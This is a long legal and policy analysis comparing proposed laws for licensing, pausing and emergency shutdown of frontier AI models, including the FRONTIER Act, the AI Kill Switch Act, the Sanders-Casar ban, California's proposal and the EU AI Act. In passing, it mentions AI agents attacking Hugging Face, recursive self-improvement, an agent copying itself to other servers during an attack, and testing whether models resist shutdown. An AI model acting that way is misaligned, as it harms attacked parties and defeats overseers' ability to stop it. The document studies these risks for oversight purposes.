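The Commission can also suspend a licence. It normally has to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but it can skip both when public safety requires it. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down at once, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant did not restart for two years. Because the plant was licensed, the Commission knew who ran it, had inspectors inside, and could compare the operators' conduct with written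 conditions. In July 2026, by contrast, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### Who pays for delay

While officials hesitate, the public bears the risk under an emergency power, but the developer loses sales under a licensing regime. Drug law shows how much this difference matters, because Congress switched it from one default to the other.

Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted the safety evidence. She kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. If she had let one of those deadlines pass, the drug would have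 gone on sale automatically. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that no new drug could be sold until the agency approved it.

Since then, delay has cost drug companies money, and in 1992 they agreed to pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers in return for target dates for its decisions. AI developers would probably want a well-staffed regulator for the same reason. Delay also harms patients who would have benefited from a good drug, and they rarely know it. An official who approves a harmful product will face angry hearings, while one who holds up a useful product for a year usually won't, so licensing officials tend to be too cautious.

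### The Boeing 737 MAX after its approval

Once officials approve a product, inaction means yes, because the product stays on the market until someone suspends the approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a MAX crashed in Indonesia after its flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and 189 people died. The FAA sent pilots instructions for handling the fault and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December the agency's analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. No law required the FAA to ground the plane at any particular level of estimated risk.

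On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, and Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said the agency's review gave no basis for grounding the plane. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, hours after Canada did, and cited satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents.

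Elwell held that the FAA acts on data, and three days is not long to wait for data. But the FAA already had the December estimate, and Congress had given it broad authority to ground aircraft. It also had a reason to hesitate that had little to do with data. It had certified the design itself, and a grounding would suggest that it had made a mistake. A Secretary who had licensed a frontier model would have the same reason to hesitate.

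A mandated halt tied to the FAA's risk estimate might have forced the decision in December 2018, three months before the second crash. For example, Congress could have required the FAA to ground any airliner model forecast to have more than a set number of crashes, unless the agency's head published reasons for not doing so. Analysts might then have felt pressure to lower their estimates, but the FAA's head would still have had to sign the decision to keep the MAX flying.

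Expiry dates on licences would not fully solve this. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, if a licence holder applies to renew in time, the old licence continues until the agency decides. A slow agency could therefore leave an AI model on the market for years after its licence was due to expire, unless Congress wrote a different default into the statute.

### What Hawley and Blumenthal would require

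The bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate looks like a licensing law. The developer of a model above the computing threshold could not deploy it until it had joined the Energy Department's testing program and handed over whatever the department requested, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. Anyone who broke these rules would pay at least $1 million a day.

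But the department could not refuse permission, since developers would not have to pass the tests. A developer could apparently release its model before the department had finished testing it. The bill also provides no new funding for the program, which makes slow testing more likely. The prohibition pressures developers to cooperate, but it does not stop a developer that cooperates from releasing a dangerous model. It also applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so a company could use an untested model internally.

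Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" and predicted that it would turn into active regulation. The bill's timetable supports the prediction, since the department would have to send Congress recommendations, including on licensing, within 360 days. Legislators would then vote on a licence requirement with a year of test results available, so they would be better informed than if they voted in 2026.

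The bill's testing program would expire after seven years, but its section forbidding deployment has no expiry date. If Congress let the program lapse, the law would still require developers to take part in it. A court would probably excuse them, but Congress could easily avoid this drafting problem by having both expire together.

According to the summary from Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary license the independent organizations that judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough. If she never licensed one, those developers' models would keep running without an assessor.

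### The Sanders-Casar ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid much more. It would ban superintelligence permanently and impose a pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before building a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution.

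The sponsors present the bill partly as a way to make companies keep their promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their models outgrew their safeguards, and claimed that none had taken meaningful steps to back up those promises. Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, but a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes.

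If President Trump thinks the danger is a hoax, he can defeat an emergency-order power by not using it. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, doing nothing would leave the pause in place and freeze the industry he wants to promote, so he would have to set up the department. He could then appoint a Secretary who wrote weak rules and approved everything, and the pause would end without much protection in its place.

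Even a president who wanted to move quickly would need time. The Department of Homeland Security opened two months after Congress created it in 2002, but the government built it from existing agencies. Writing safety rules with public comment usually takes a year or more, so the pause would probably last at least that long.

In March 2026, Sanders also introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress enacted a law protecting the public from AI. This would keep the decision with elected representatives but make the halt very hard to lift. Because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, 41 senators could keep the moratorium in place indefinitely, even if most of Congress and the public wanted it to end.

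### Limits on using AI to build AI

Developers already use their models to help build the next ones. In recursive self-improvement, a model would design its own successor without people. This might leave officials less time to act than any other danger from frontier AI, since each new model could arrive before anyone had finished testing the last. Sanders's press release on the Sanders-Casar bill, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, lists the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans" among the abilities that the bill would halt.

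California's panel of experts proposed a cap instead. According to Random Lengths News, the recommendations that Governor Newsom released on 18 November would give the state power to limit how far companies develop and use recursive self-improvement, and would have the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards. These are proposals for a law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would have a large say in what happens to them. A cap set by the legislature itself would bind companies from the day the law took effect. If the law only gave officials the power to set a cap, there would be no limit until they acted, much as with an emergency order.

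The legislature would also have to decide what a cap measures. It could limit the share of a company's computing power that AI-run research uses, or require a person to approve each major design decision. Either rule would be hard for outsiders to check, because only the developer can see how much of its research its models do.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he would also let the government block models that fail independent safety tests, and would place outside evaluators with "employee-like access" in the companies. These evaluators could check compliance with a cap as well as with a waiting period.

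A waiting period resembles the drug law before 1962, because the company may go ahead when the time runs out. It gives officials time to examine a model but doesn't guarantee that they will. That may be enough if the agency is well staffed, and it limits the harm a slow agency can do. Casar answered Amodei by repeating his call for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

| Proposal | What companies may not do | If officials do nothing |
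|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Release a large model without joining the testing program | A developer that has joined may release it |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing that depends on a licence for the model | Models keep running |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Develop advanced AI before the new department has rules | The pause continues |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Build or release superintelligence | The ban stays in force, but someone has to enforce it |
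| California's cap | Exceed the state's limit on AI that builds AI | There is no limit unless the legislature sets one |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use a new model to build its successor for 60 to 90 days | The wait ends and the company may proceed |

### How much of the decision Congress would have made

Supporters can make a strong democratic argument for these laws. A vote to forbid unlicensed models burdens identifiable companies and their customers from the day the law takes effect, and they know which legislators to blame. Schoenbrod wanted legislators to cast this kind of vote. An emergency power, by contrast, burdens nobody until an official uses it. Under a law that forbids unlicensed models, Congress itself also prohibits the release, and the official decides only whether to lift the prohibition.

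This argument is strong for the prohibition but much weaker for the approvals. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" and leaves the Commission to decide what that means. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), a federal appeals court called the law "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it gave an agency without detailed instructions. An AI licensing law with a similar standard would let one Secretary approve every model and another approve none. The Secretary would also use this discretion on every frontier model, whereas an emergency power might be used once in several years. Congress would have decided that somebody must check these models, but not how safe they have to be.

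A complete ban on superintelligence would require no official to approve anything, but it still has this problem because its definition is open to interpretation. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The press release of 23 September changed this to "exceeds" and "most domains". The first version might cover a model that is about as good as a competent professional at many office jobs, while the second would probably exclude it. Neither specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or with the best expert in each field. The new department would have to decide, and its decision could determine whether a company is selling a legal product or committing a crime.

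The bill's list of forbidden "superintelligence precursor characteristics" has the same weakness. Roll Call reported that it includes the capacity to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the first would cover any model that can write a convincing scam email. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs, so he doesn't intend that result. But if the wording covers far more than the sponsors want, officials will choose which violations to pursue, and they will regain through enforcement the discretion that the ban was supposed to remove.

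Congress could narrow the gap by requiring an AI system to have several characteristics at once. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence this way, covering only AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match people in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that escape control. The bill uses this definition only for research and advice, but the definition would be a better basis for a criminal ban than a list in which any one item is enough.

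### Making officials carry out a mandate

People outside the government can sometimes enforce a mandated halt, but not an emergency power. Two cases about execution drugs show the difference. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs that states planned to use on them. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts normally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. In *Cook v. FDA* (2013), other prisoners objected to imports of an unapproved anesthetic. The statute said that the agency "shall" refuse such drugs, and a federal appeals court ordered it to comply.

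If an AI statute provided that the Secretary "shall" suspend a model after a certain event, a bank that the model had attacked could ask a judge to order her to do so. The bank would have no such right under the AI Kill Switch Act, which provides that the Secretary "may" act. This matters to the argument's fourth premise, because contesting a decision ought to include contesting a failure to act. But a lawsuit would take weeks, and the bank would have to prove that the event had happened.

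Regulators can take decades to apply even a strict mandate. The Delaney Clause of 1958 forbids food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. In 1990 the Food and Drug Administration banned the dye Red No. 3 from cosmetics because it caused tumors in rats. It did not ban the dye from food until January 2025, after campaigners had petitioned it to do so.

### Incumbents, politics and speech

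Large companies can often cope with a licence requirement more easily than small ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a licensing agency for powerful models to the Senate in May 2023, and critics suspected that he wanted to keep competitors out. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has warned that the largest companies' agendas could shape federal AI policy, as Biometric Update reported. Fines could also favor large companies. At the Hawley-Blumenthal minimum of $1 million a day, a year of violations would cost $365 million, enough to bankrupt most start-ups but only about 7% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion a year.

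A high computing threshold partly addresses this concern, because few small companies train models above 10²⁶ operations. It doesn't stop large companies from influencing how officials apply the standards. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and an international panel found in October 2019 that the agency's staff had not properly understood the software involved in the crashes. An AI regulator that cannot match developers' salaries may end up relying on the developers in the same way.

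Conservative critics worry more about the government. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepted that the dangers deserve to be taken seriously, but it objected to letting a cabinet department decide which AI systems may proceed and warned of politicization. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic supports this objection. To label the company a supply-chain risk, officials had to accuse it of something, and a judge could examine the accusation. With a licensing power, they could have blocked it by leaving its application unanswered. Congress could address this by setting a deadline for decisions, and courts can already order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed.

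If models count as speech, the Constitution may require the government to decide on a licence by a deadline. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required a state board to approve films before anyone showed them. Under the ruling, a censorship board must approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and must prove that the film is unprotected. These requirements come close to forbidding a law under which inaction means no. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, so a developer that wanted to publish its model's weights would probably rely on both cases. The government would answer that it regulates what models can do, and that nobody reads weights for the ideas in them. No court has settled whether these protections apply to AI models.

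### When the law stops something useful

Legislators can correct a mistaken mandated halt, but they respond mainly to losses that voters notice. In March 1977 the Food and Drug Administration cited the Delaney Clause in announcing a ban on saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, after large doses gave rats bladder cancer. Diabetics and dieters complained, and in November Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that the cancer came from a process in rats that does not occur in people, and the label requirement ended in 2000.

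Congress was right about saccharin, but it acted long before scientists knew that. It was responding to millions of people who wanted to keep using a product, and it might have done the same if the danger to people had been real. A mandated halt of a popular AI model could provoke the same reaction within days, whether or not the model was dangerous.

Licences create the opposite problem. If the new department refused a model that could have helped doctors find cancers earlier, the patients it would have helped would never have used it and would have little reason to write to their representatives. Roll Call quoted Brendan Steinhauser, who supports a shutdown power, as wanting "a more measured approach" than the Sanders-Casar bill. One such approach would let developers offer an unapproved model to a limited group, as drug regulators let some seriously ill patients take drugs that are still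 in trials. Officials would learn more about the model from its use, and some people outside the company could tell Congress what they would lose if it were refused.

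## Emergency orders that take effect before a hearing

A company that receives an emergency order has to stop first and argue afterwards, even if the official has made a mistake, whereas a company that needs a licence argues its case before it acts. The claim that an emergency order is democratic therefore relies heavily on the argument's fourth premise, that people can still contest what the official did. Whether they can depends on procedural details, such as who hears the complaint and whether the order stands if nobody answers the complaint.

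### The FRONTIER Act's first 45 days

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the text before the U.S. House, the Secretary of Commerce can begin with a provisional order to suspend a frontier model, which needs only a "preliminary determination" that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem, but the bill sets no minimum time for this. If the Secretary thinks the risk is too imminent for any warning, the Secretary must explain why in writing, serve the explanation with the order, and give the developer a prompt chance to fix the problem afterwards.

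The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must describe the conduct that creates the risk and state what would end the suspension. The official who issues it can limit it, for example to one group of users or to uses that lack a particular safeguard. Unless the official decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer can't avoid it by releasing a slightly altered copy. It also binds anyone who knowingly helps the developer continue the suspended conduct, which could include a cloud company that keeps the model running.

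By 4 March, four committees of Congress must receive a copy of the order and the preliminary reasons for it. In June, six days after Anthropic switched its models off, House members were still asking Howard Lutnick for his reasons.

The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. She must give the developer all the information she relied on and show "adequate evidence" for the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase. In federal contracting, where officials need adequate evidence to suspend a contractor, courts have compared it to the probable cause police need for an arrest, which is well short of proof.

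The Secretary would choose the hearing officer and make the final decision on her own order. The Supreme Court generally lets an agency investigate and judge the same case, so this is probably lawful. But having just publicly called a model dangerous, the Secretary would find it awkward to rule that she was wrong.

The provisional order lapses on 15 April, 45 days after the developer received it, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner. To keep the model off for longer, the Secretary needs a final order, which requires a full written finding and a decision on any hearing the developer requested. If she never makes that decision, the suspension ends. This is a good default because the government can't prolong a suspension by delaying. She also can't issue a second provisional order without materially different facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and she can renew it on a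 new finding.

### When a court may review the order

The developer's access to a judge is much more limited. The bill bars courts from reviewing, blocking or pausing a provisional order "before a final order has been issued". After that, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn the order if it is arbitrary. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the judge pauses it. The summary from Lori Trahan's office mentions the court review but omits that the developer must wait for a final order.

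If Lutnick had used this procedure for the June order, Anthropic would have had until 22 June to request a hearing, and he would have had until as late as 22 July to decide. Because he withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, there would have been no final order, and no court could have reviewed the suspension. Courts sometimes decide a moot case if the dispute ended too quickly to litigate and is likely to happen again, but that exception can't give a court jurisdiction that a statute withholds.

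In this respect, a developer would be worse off under the FRONTIER Act than under the export law that Lutnick used. The export law let Legion LegalTech argue immediately that the department had exceeded its powers, but under the FRONTIER Act a judge would probably dismiss a suit like Legion's at the start.

Three other parts of the bill might allow earlier court review. The clearest is an exception for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's "structure or authority" under the Act, violates the Constitution. The wording resembles the Supreme Court's ruling in *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), which let companies challenge an agency's structure in court without first finishing the agency's proceedings.

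This exception doesn't obviously cover a claim that a particular order punishes a developer for its speech, which is the kind of claim Anthropic won against the Pentagon. The developer could cite *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case brought by a CIA employee who was dismissed after he said he was gay. The Supreme Court refused to read a statute as barring constitutional claims from court unless Congress had clearly intended that. The government could reply that by listing the constitutional claims it allows, the bill clearly excludes the rest. The developer would probably win this argument, because judges are very reluctant to leave a claim of unconstitutional punishment with no court to hear it, but the Secretary could lift the order before the court ruled.

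The bill's exclusivity clause offers a second route because it lets a developer sue over restrictions "not taken in accordance with this section". That seems to cover a provisional order with no written explanation for skipping the warning, or a second order on the same facts. But the sponsors probably wrote the clause for orders under other laws, and if it covered every alleged defect in a provisional order, the bar on early review would have no effect. A judge might accept the argument when a required document is missing but reject it when the dispute is about evidence.

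The developer could also disobey and wait for the attorney general to sue. The bill bars the court in that suit from reconsidering the validity of a final order but does not mention provisional orders, so the developer could argue that it may challenge a provisional order in its defense. The general bar on review would probably defeat this argument. Disobeying to get a hearing would also be reckless, since 18 days of disobedience could cost $180 million in civil penalties, and a person who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

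If prosecutors brought criminal charges, the defense would be much stronger. In *Touby*, the Supreme Court upheld the attorney general's temporary drug bans but agreed with the government that a defendant could challenge the ban at trial, even though the statute barred direct review.

None of these routes would reliably help a developer whose only objection is that the Secretary has misread the evidence, and that is likely to be the most common objection.

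### How long someone can wait for a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's property without due process of law, which usually means a hearing first. Courts have long made an exception for emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse had rotted, and demanded that the company hand them over to be destroyed. The company wanted a hearing first, but the Supreme Court sided with the city because the owner could sue afterwards, and the inspectors' opinion would not bind the court in that suit.

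*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981) is a closer parallel to AI. A 1977 law required federal inspectors to stop a surface mine at once if it put the public in immediate danger. The Court upheld the power, partly because a mine operator could ask for temporary relief, get an answer within five days and then go to court. The Court also thought the law defined the danger specifically enough to reduce mistakes. The FRONTIER Act is weaker on both points. Its fastest route to an answer is an application to lift the order, which the Secretary must decide within 14 days, and its definition of "imminent" adds little.

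Courts usually decide how much process is enough with the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The agency had ended George Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding an oral hearing. The Court weighed how much the decision mattered to him, the risk of a mistake and how much a hearing would reduce it, and the burden a hearing would place on the government. It ruled against him, partly because the agency relied mostly on medical records and would pay him everything it owed if he later won.

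An AI developer has a stronger case than Eldridge on the first two points. Its customers may leave during a suspension, and no later ruling can restore the lost time. The evidence will often be ambiguous test results about a system the developer understands better than the government, so its reply could prevent a mistake. But if a model may help someone kill thousands of people, the government's interest in acting first outweighs both points. The test therefore supports stopping the model before a hearing, but it gives much less support for delaying the hearing by weeks once the model is off, because holding it then would endanger nobody.

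*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) is the developer's best precedent. New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing but ruled for him because the law did not assure him a prompt decision afterwards. He could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. A developer under an 18-day order would be in the same position.

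The government would cite *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), in which the Court allowed regulators to suspend a bank officer even though he might wait 90 days for a decision. But a grand jury had already indicted him, so someone outside the agency had examined the evidence. The government would also cite *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950). The Food and Drug Administration had seized shipments of a food supplement, and the Court held that the seller could not sue to challenge the agency's preliminary finding. But the government still had to justify each seizure before a judge, and under the FRONTIER Act it may never have to justify an emergency order that way.

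Developers would still have a right to answer the evidence in national security cases. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon, and a federal appeals court held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it. The FRONTIER Act gives developers more protection, since it makes no exception for classified material when they ask for a hearing. If the warning came from a spy, the Secretary might let a dangerous model run to avoid exposing her source.

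Courts would probably uphold the power to act before a hearing, but the long wait for a judge is the part most at risk. The bill's exception for constitutional claims adds to that risk. In the first week, a developer could not argue to a judge that the evidence was weak, but it could argue that section 8 is unconstitutional because nobody independent will hear that objection. The first lawsuit would then challenge the whole emergency procedure, possibly while a dangerous model was running somewhere else.

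### The AI Kill Switch Act's procedure

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could get to court sooner. In the text before the U.S. House, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but needs neither's agreement and need not warn the company. After the order, the company has 48 hours to ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider, and the request counts as refused if there is no answer within five days. A model would therefore stay off if officials did not respond, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could eventually come back on.

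The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer, so it could file the same day and ask the judges to pause the order. Appeals courts work from the agency's written record, though, and the bill does not require the Secretary to give the company written reasons. She must explain the order in a report to Congress, but the report has no deadline, so the judges might have very little to review in the first week.

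The bigger problem is that the order has no expiry date. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to lift it once the danger has passed, and creates no procedure for asking her to after the first 48 hours. Suppose a company fixed its model on day 90. The deadline for challenging the original order would have passed, so the company would have to persuade the Secretary or find a court willing to treat her refusal as a new decision. Meanwhile, each day of disobedience could cost it $20 million, although the bill, which allows a shutdown without a prior hearing, does require one before a fine.

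The FRONTIER Act limits how long the Secretary's order can last and requires her to justify it, but it delays court review. The Kill Switch Act allows immediate court review, but the order could last indefinitely and might come with no reasons. Combining the time limit and required justification with immediate review would not be difficult, because review under the Kill Switch Act leaves the order in force unless a judge pauses it.

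### California's proposal

California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, comes closer to combining them. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and seek a temporary injunction, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened and update its safety guidance. Neither federal bill requires such an inquiry.

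The developer would be responsible first for containing a problem, and the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not act. A full shutdown would be a last resort. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) notes that the report describes several layers of intervention, although people call the power a "kill switch". According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, these include stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access, with plans agreed in advance with cloud companies.

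Requiring that the developer first fail to act addresses the most serious objection to emergency powers, that officials will use them unnecessarily. It also fits the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI contained its agents once it knew they were responsible. But the requirement could delay an order while officials checked a developer's claim that it was handling the problem. The people best placed to know would work for the developer. A short deadline would help. For example, the law could treat a developer that had not contained the model within six hours as unable to do so.

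The proposal has no legal force until the legislature passes it. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier shutdown requirement in 2024 and revived the idea in a September order (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). On 23 November he said that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return on 7 December (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). In a regular session, California's constitution makes them wait 30 days before acting on a new bill, unless three-quarters of each house votes to waive this rule.

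Skipping it would be a poor start for a power whose democratic authority depends on legislators having considered it beforehand. Newsom has a reason to hurry, since an attack could come at any time, but Xavier Becerra, who succeeds him in January, has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations. Waiting would probably take a few weeks or months, and it would give hospitals and developers time to point out problems in the text.

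A California shutdown law might survive even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced. The Act's emergency procedure is exclusive only for federal officials, and its ban on new state duties covers transparency, outside audits and incident reporting but not shutdowns. Because the ban would block new state reporting deadlines and audits, however, California might not learn of a danger in time to order a shutdown. A developer could also argue that separate state and federal shutdown powers would conflict, especially if one government ordered a model off when the other had decided to leave it on.

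### The European Commission's powers

The European Union can already take a model off the market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include those behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT.

Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to show compliance, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 it can then "request" that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum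 would be $150 million. The FRONTIER Act's civil penalties would reach that amount after 15 days.

A developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure like this. If the matter is too urgent, the Commission can act first, but it must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review its decision. The Act sets no fixed number of days for this later hearing. The developer can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the measure and to suspend it while the case is pending.

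The procedure looks designed more for a developer that resists regulation over several months than for an attack in progress. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" and can make the developer's promises binding, a more formal version of the bargain Lutnick and Anthropic reached in private. The power concerns models on the EU market, so it would probably not cover a model a company uses only internally, like the unreleased one in the Hugging Face attack. Measures under Article 93 also do not expire automatically.

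### A court decision within 24 hours

American law already has a faster way to bring in a judge. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, Congress wanted a way to close a failing financial company without bankruptcy proceedings or a bailout. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act (2010) lets the Treasury Secretary put such a company under the control of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, but only after several people agree.

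For most companies, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the insurance corporation's board must recommend the seizure in writing. The Treasury Secretary must then consult the president and find that the company is in default or close to it, that its failure would seriously harm financial stability, and that no private rescue is available. If the company's directors don't consent, the Secretary must petition the federal district court in Washington. The petition is secret because news of it could start a panic, but the company gets notice and can oppose it at a hearing.

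The judge has 24 hours to rule and reviews only whether the Secretary was arbitrary in concluding that the company is a financial company and that it is in default or in danger of default. If the judge does not rule in time, the petition succeeds automatically. The company can appeal, but the appeal does not stop the seizure.

Dodd-Frank requires two-thirds votes, while the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary of Commerce to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but expressly lets her act without that official's agreement. Requiring a second signature would make it harder to abuse the power on impulse. It would be a weaker check than the Dodd-Frank votes if the president could fire both officials at will, and each extra signature would take time during an attack.

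The 24-hour ruling is easier to borrow, but a judge would struggle to understand a bank's balance sheet in a day, and evidence about what a model might do next week could be even harder to understand. Because approval is automatic if the judge doesn't rule in time, a judge who is too busy or confused to decide helps the government. Even so, government lawyers will probably prepare better evidence if they have to face a judge and the company's lawyers the next day.

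For AI, it would make more sense to issue the order first and have a court rule soon afterwards. Emergency wiretaps under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act work this way. The attorney general can start the surveillance at once but must apply to a court within seven days and must stop if the court refuses. Congress could let the Secretary suspend a model immediately, require her to file her evidence in court within two days, and end the suspension on the eighth day unless a judge found the evidence adequate. This would shut off the model as quickly as the present bill would, and a short suspension like the one in June would have gone before a judge.

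| Law or proposal | Warning before the order | Earliest review by a court | When the order ends by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, unless the risk is too imminent | After a final order, with narrow exceptions | After 45 days, or 90 for a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None required | Immediately | Never |
| California's proposal | The developer has the first chance to act | Immediately | No fixed date, but officials must lift it when the danger passes |
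| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Ten working days, unless urgent | Immediately | Never |
| Dodd-Frank seizure | Notice of the court petition | Before the seizure | After three years, with limited extensions |

### Misuse and false confidence

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has objected that officials could misuse a federal shutdown power and that it could give the public false confidence.

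The fear of misuse is reasonable, and the danger is greatest with the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders. A Secretary who wanted to hurt a company could briefly suspend its model in the week of a major launch, let customers move to a rival, and lift the order before the hearing, without having to win in court. She would have to give four committees her reasons within three days, and a baseless accusation might embarrass her. The bill does not require her to publish a provisional order, though. She would have to publish her reasons for lifting one, but if she let it lapse instead, the public might hear nothing official.

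The sponsors' main answer is that the power is narrow. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, described the bill as "focusing only on the handful of companies" that build the most advanced models, and Jay Obernolte said it would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The narrow scope protects the thousands of companies outside the law, but an official with a grudge against one of the few companies it covers could still misuse the power.

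The June order gives the sponsors a better answer. In it, the government used a law written for exports to suspend models without a hearing or published reasons. If the government gets no new power, it may issue more orders of that kind. An imperfect procedure with a 45-day limit would be an improvement if officials used it instead of the export law.

The worry about false confidence is harder to answer because the legal power to shut down a model doesn't guarantee the ability to do it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can run copies on their own computers, and an order against the developer won't stop those copies. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. An agent that had copied itself elsewhere during an attack would pose the same problem.

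Lawyer Parag Amin, quoted in *Newsweek*, compared a required kill switch to a fire extinguisher. The comparison is useful because businesses have to inspect extinguishers regularly. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, and the department to check afterwards that they had obeyed an order, but it would not require a test beforehand. California would have independent experts regularly test the shutdown procedures, including whether a model could resist them. A failed test would show legislators that the power they had voted for did not work, ideally years before anyone needed it.

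False confidence could also discourage customers such as hospitals from keeping a backup. The Kill Switch Act asks the Department of Homeland Security to consider requiring that companies can move such customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

### What Congress might change

In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for adding containment language to the FRONTIER Act and for a committee markup in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Trahan's planned revision would add more incident reporting and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues, who cited Politico. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast. The reported changes do not include earlier court review of provisional orders.

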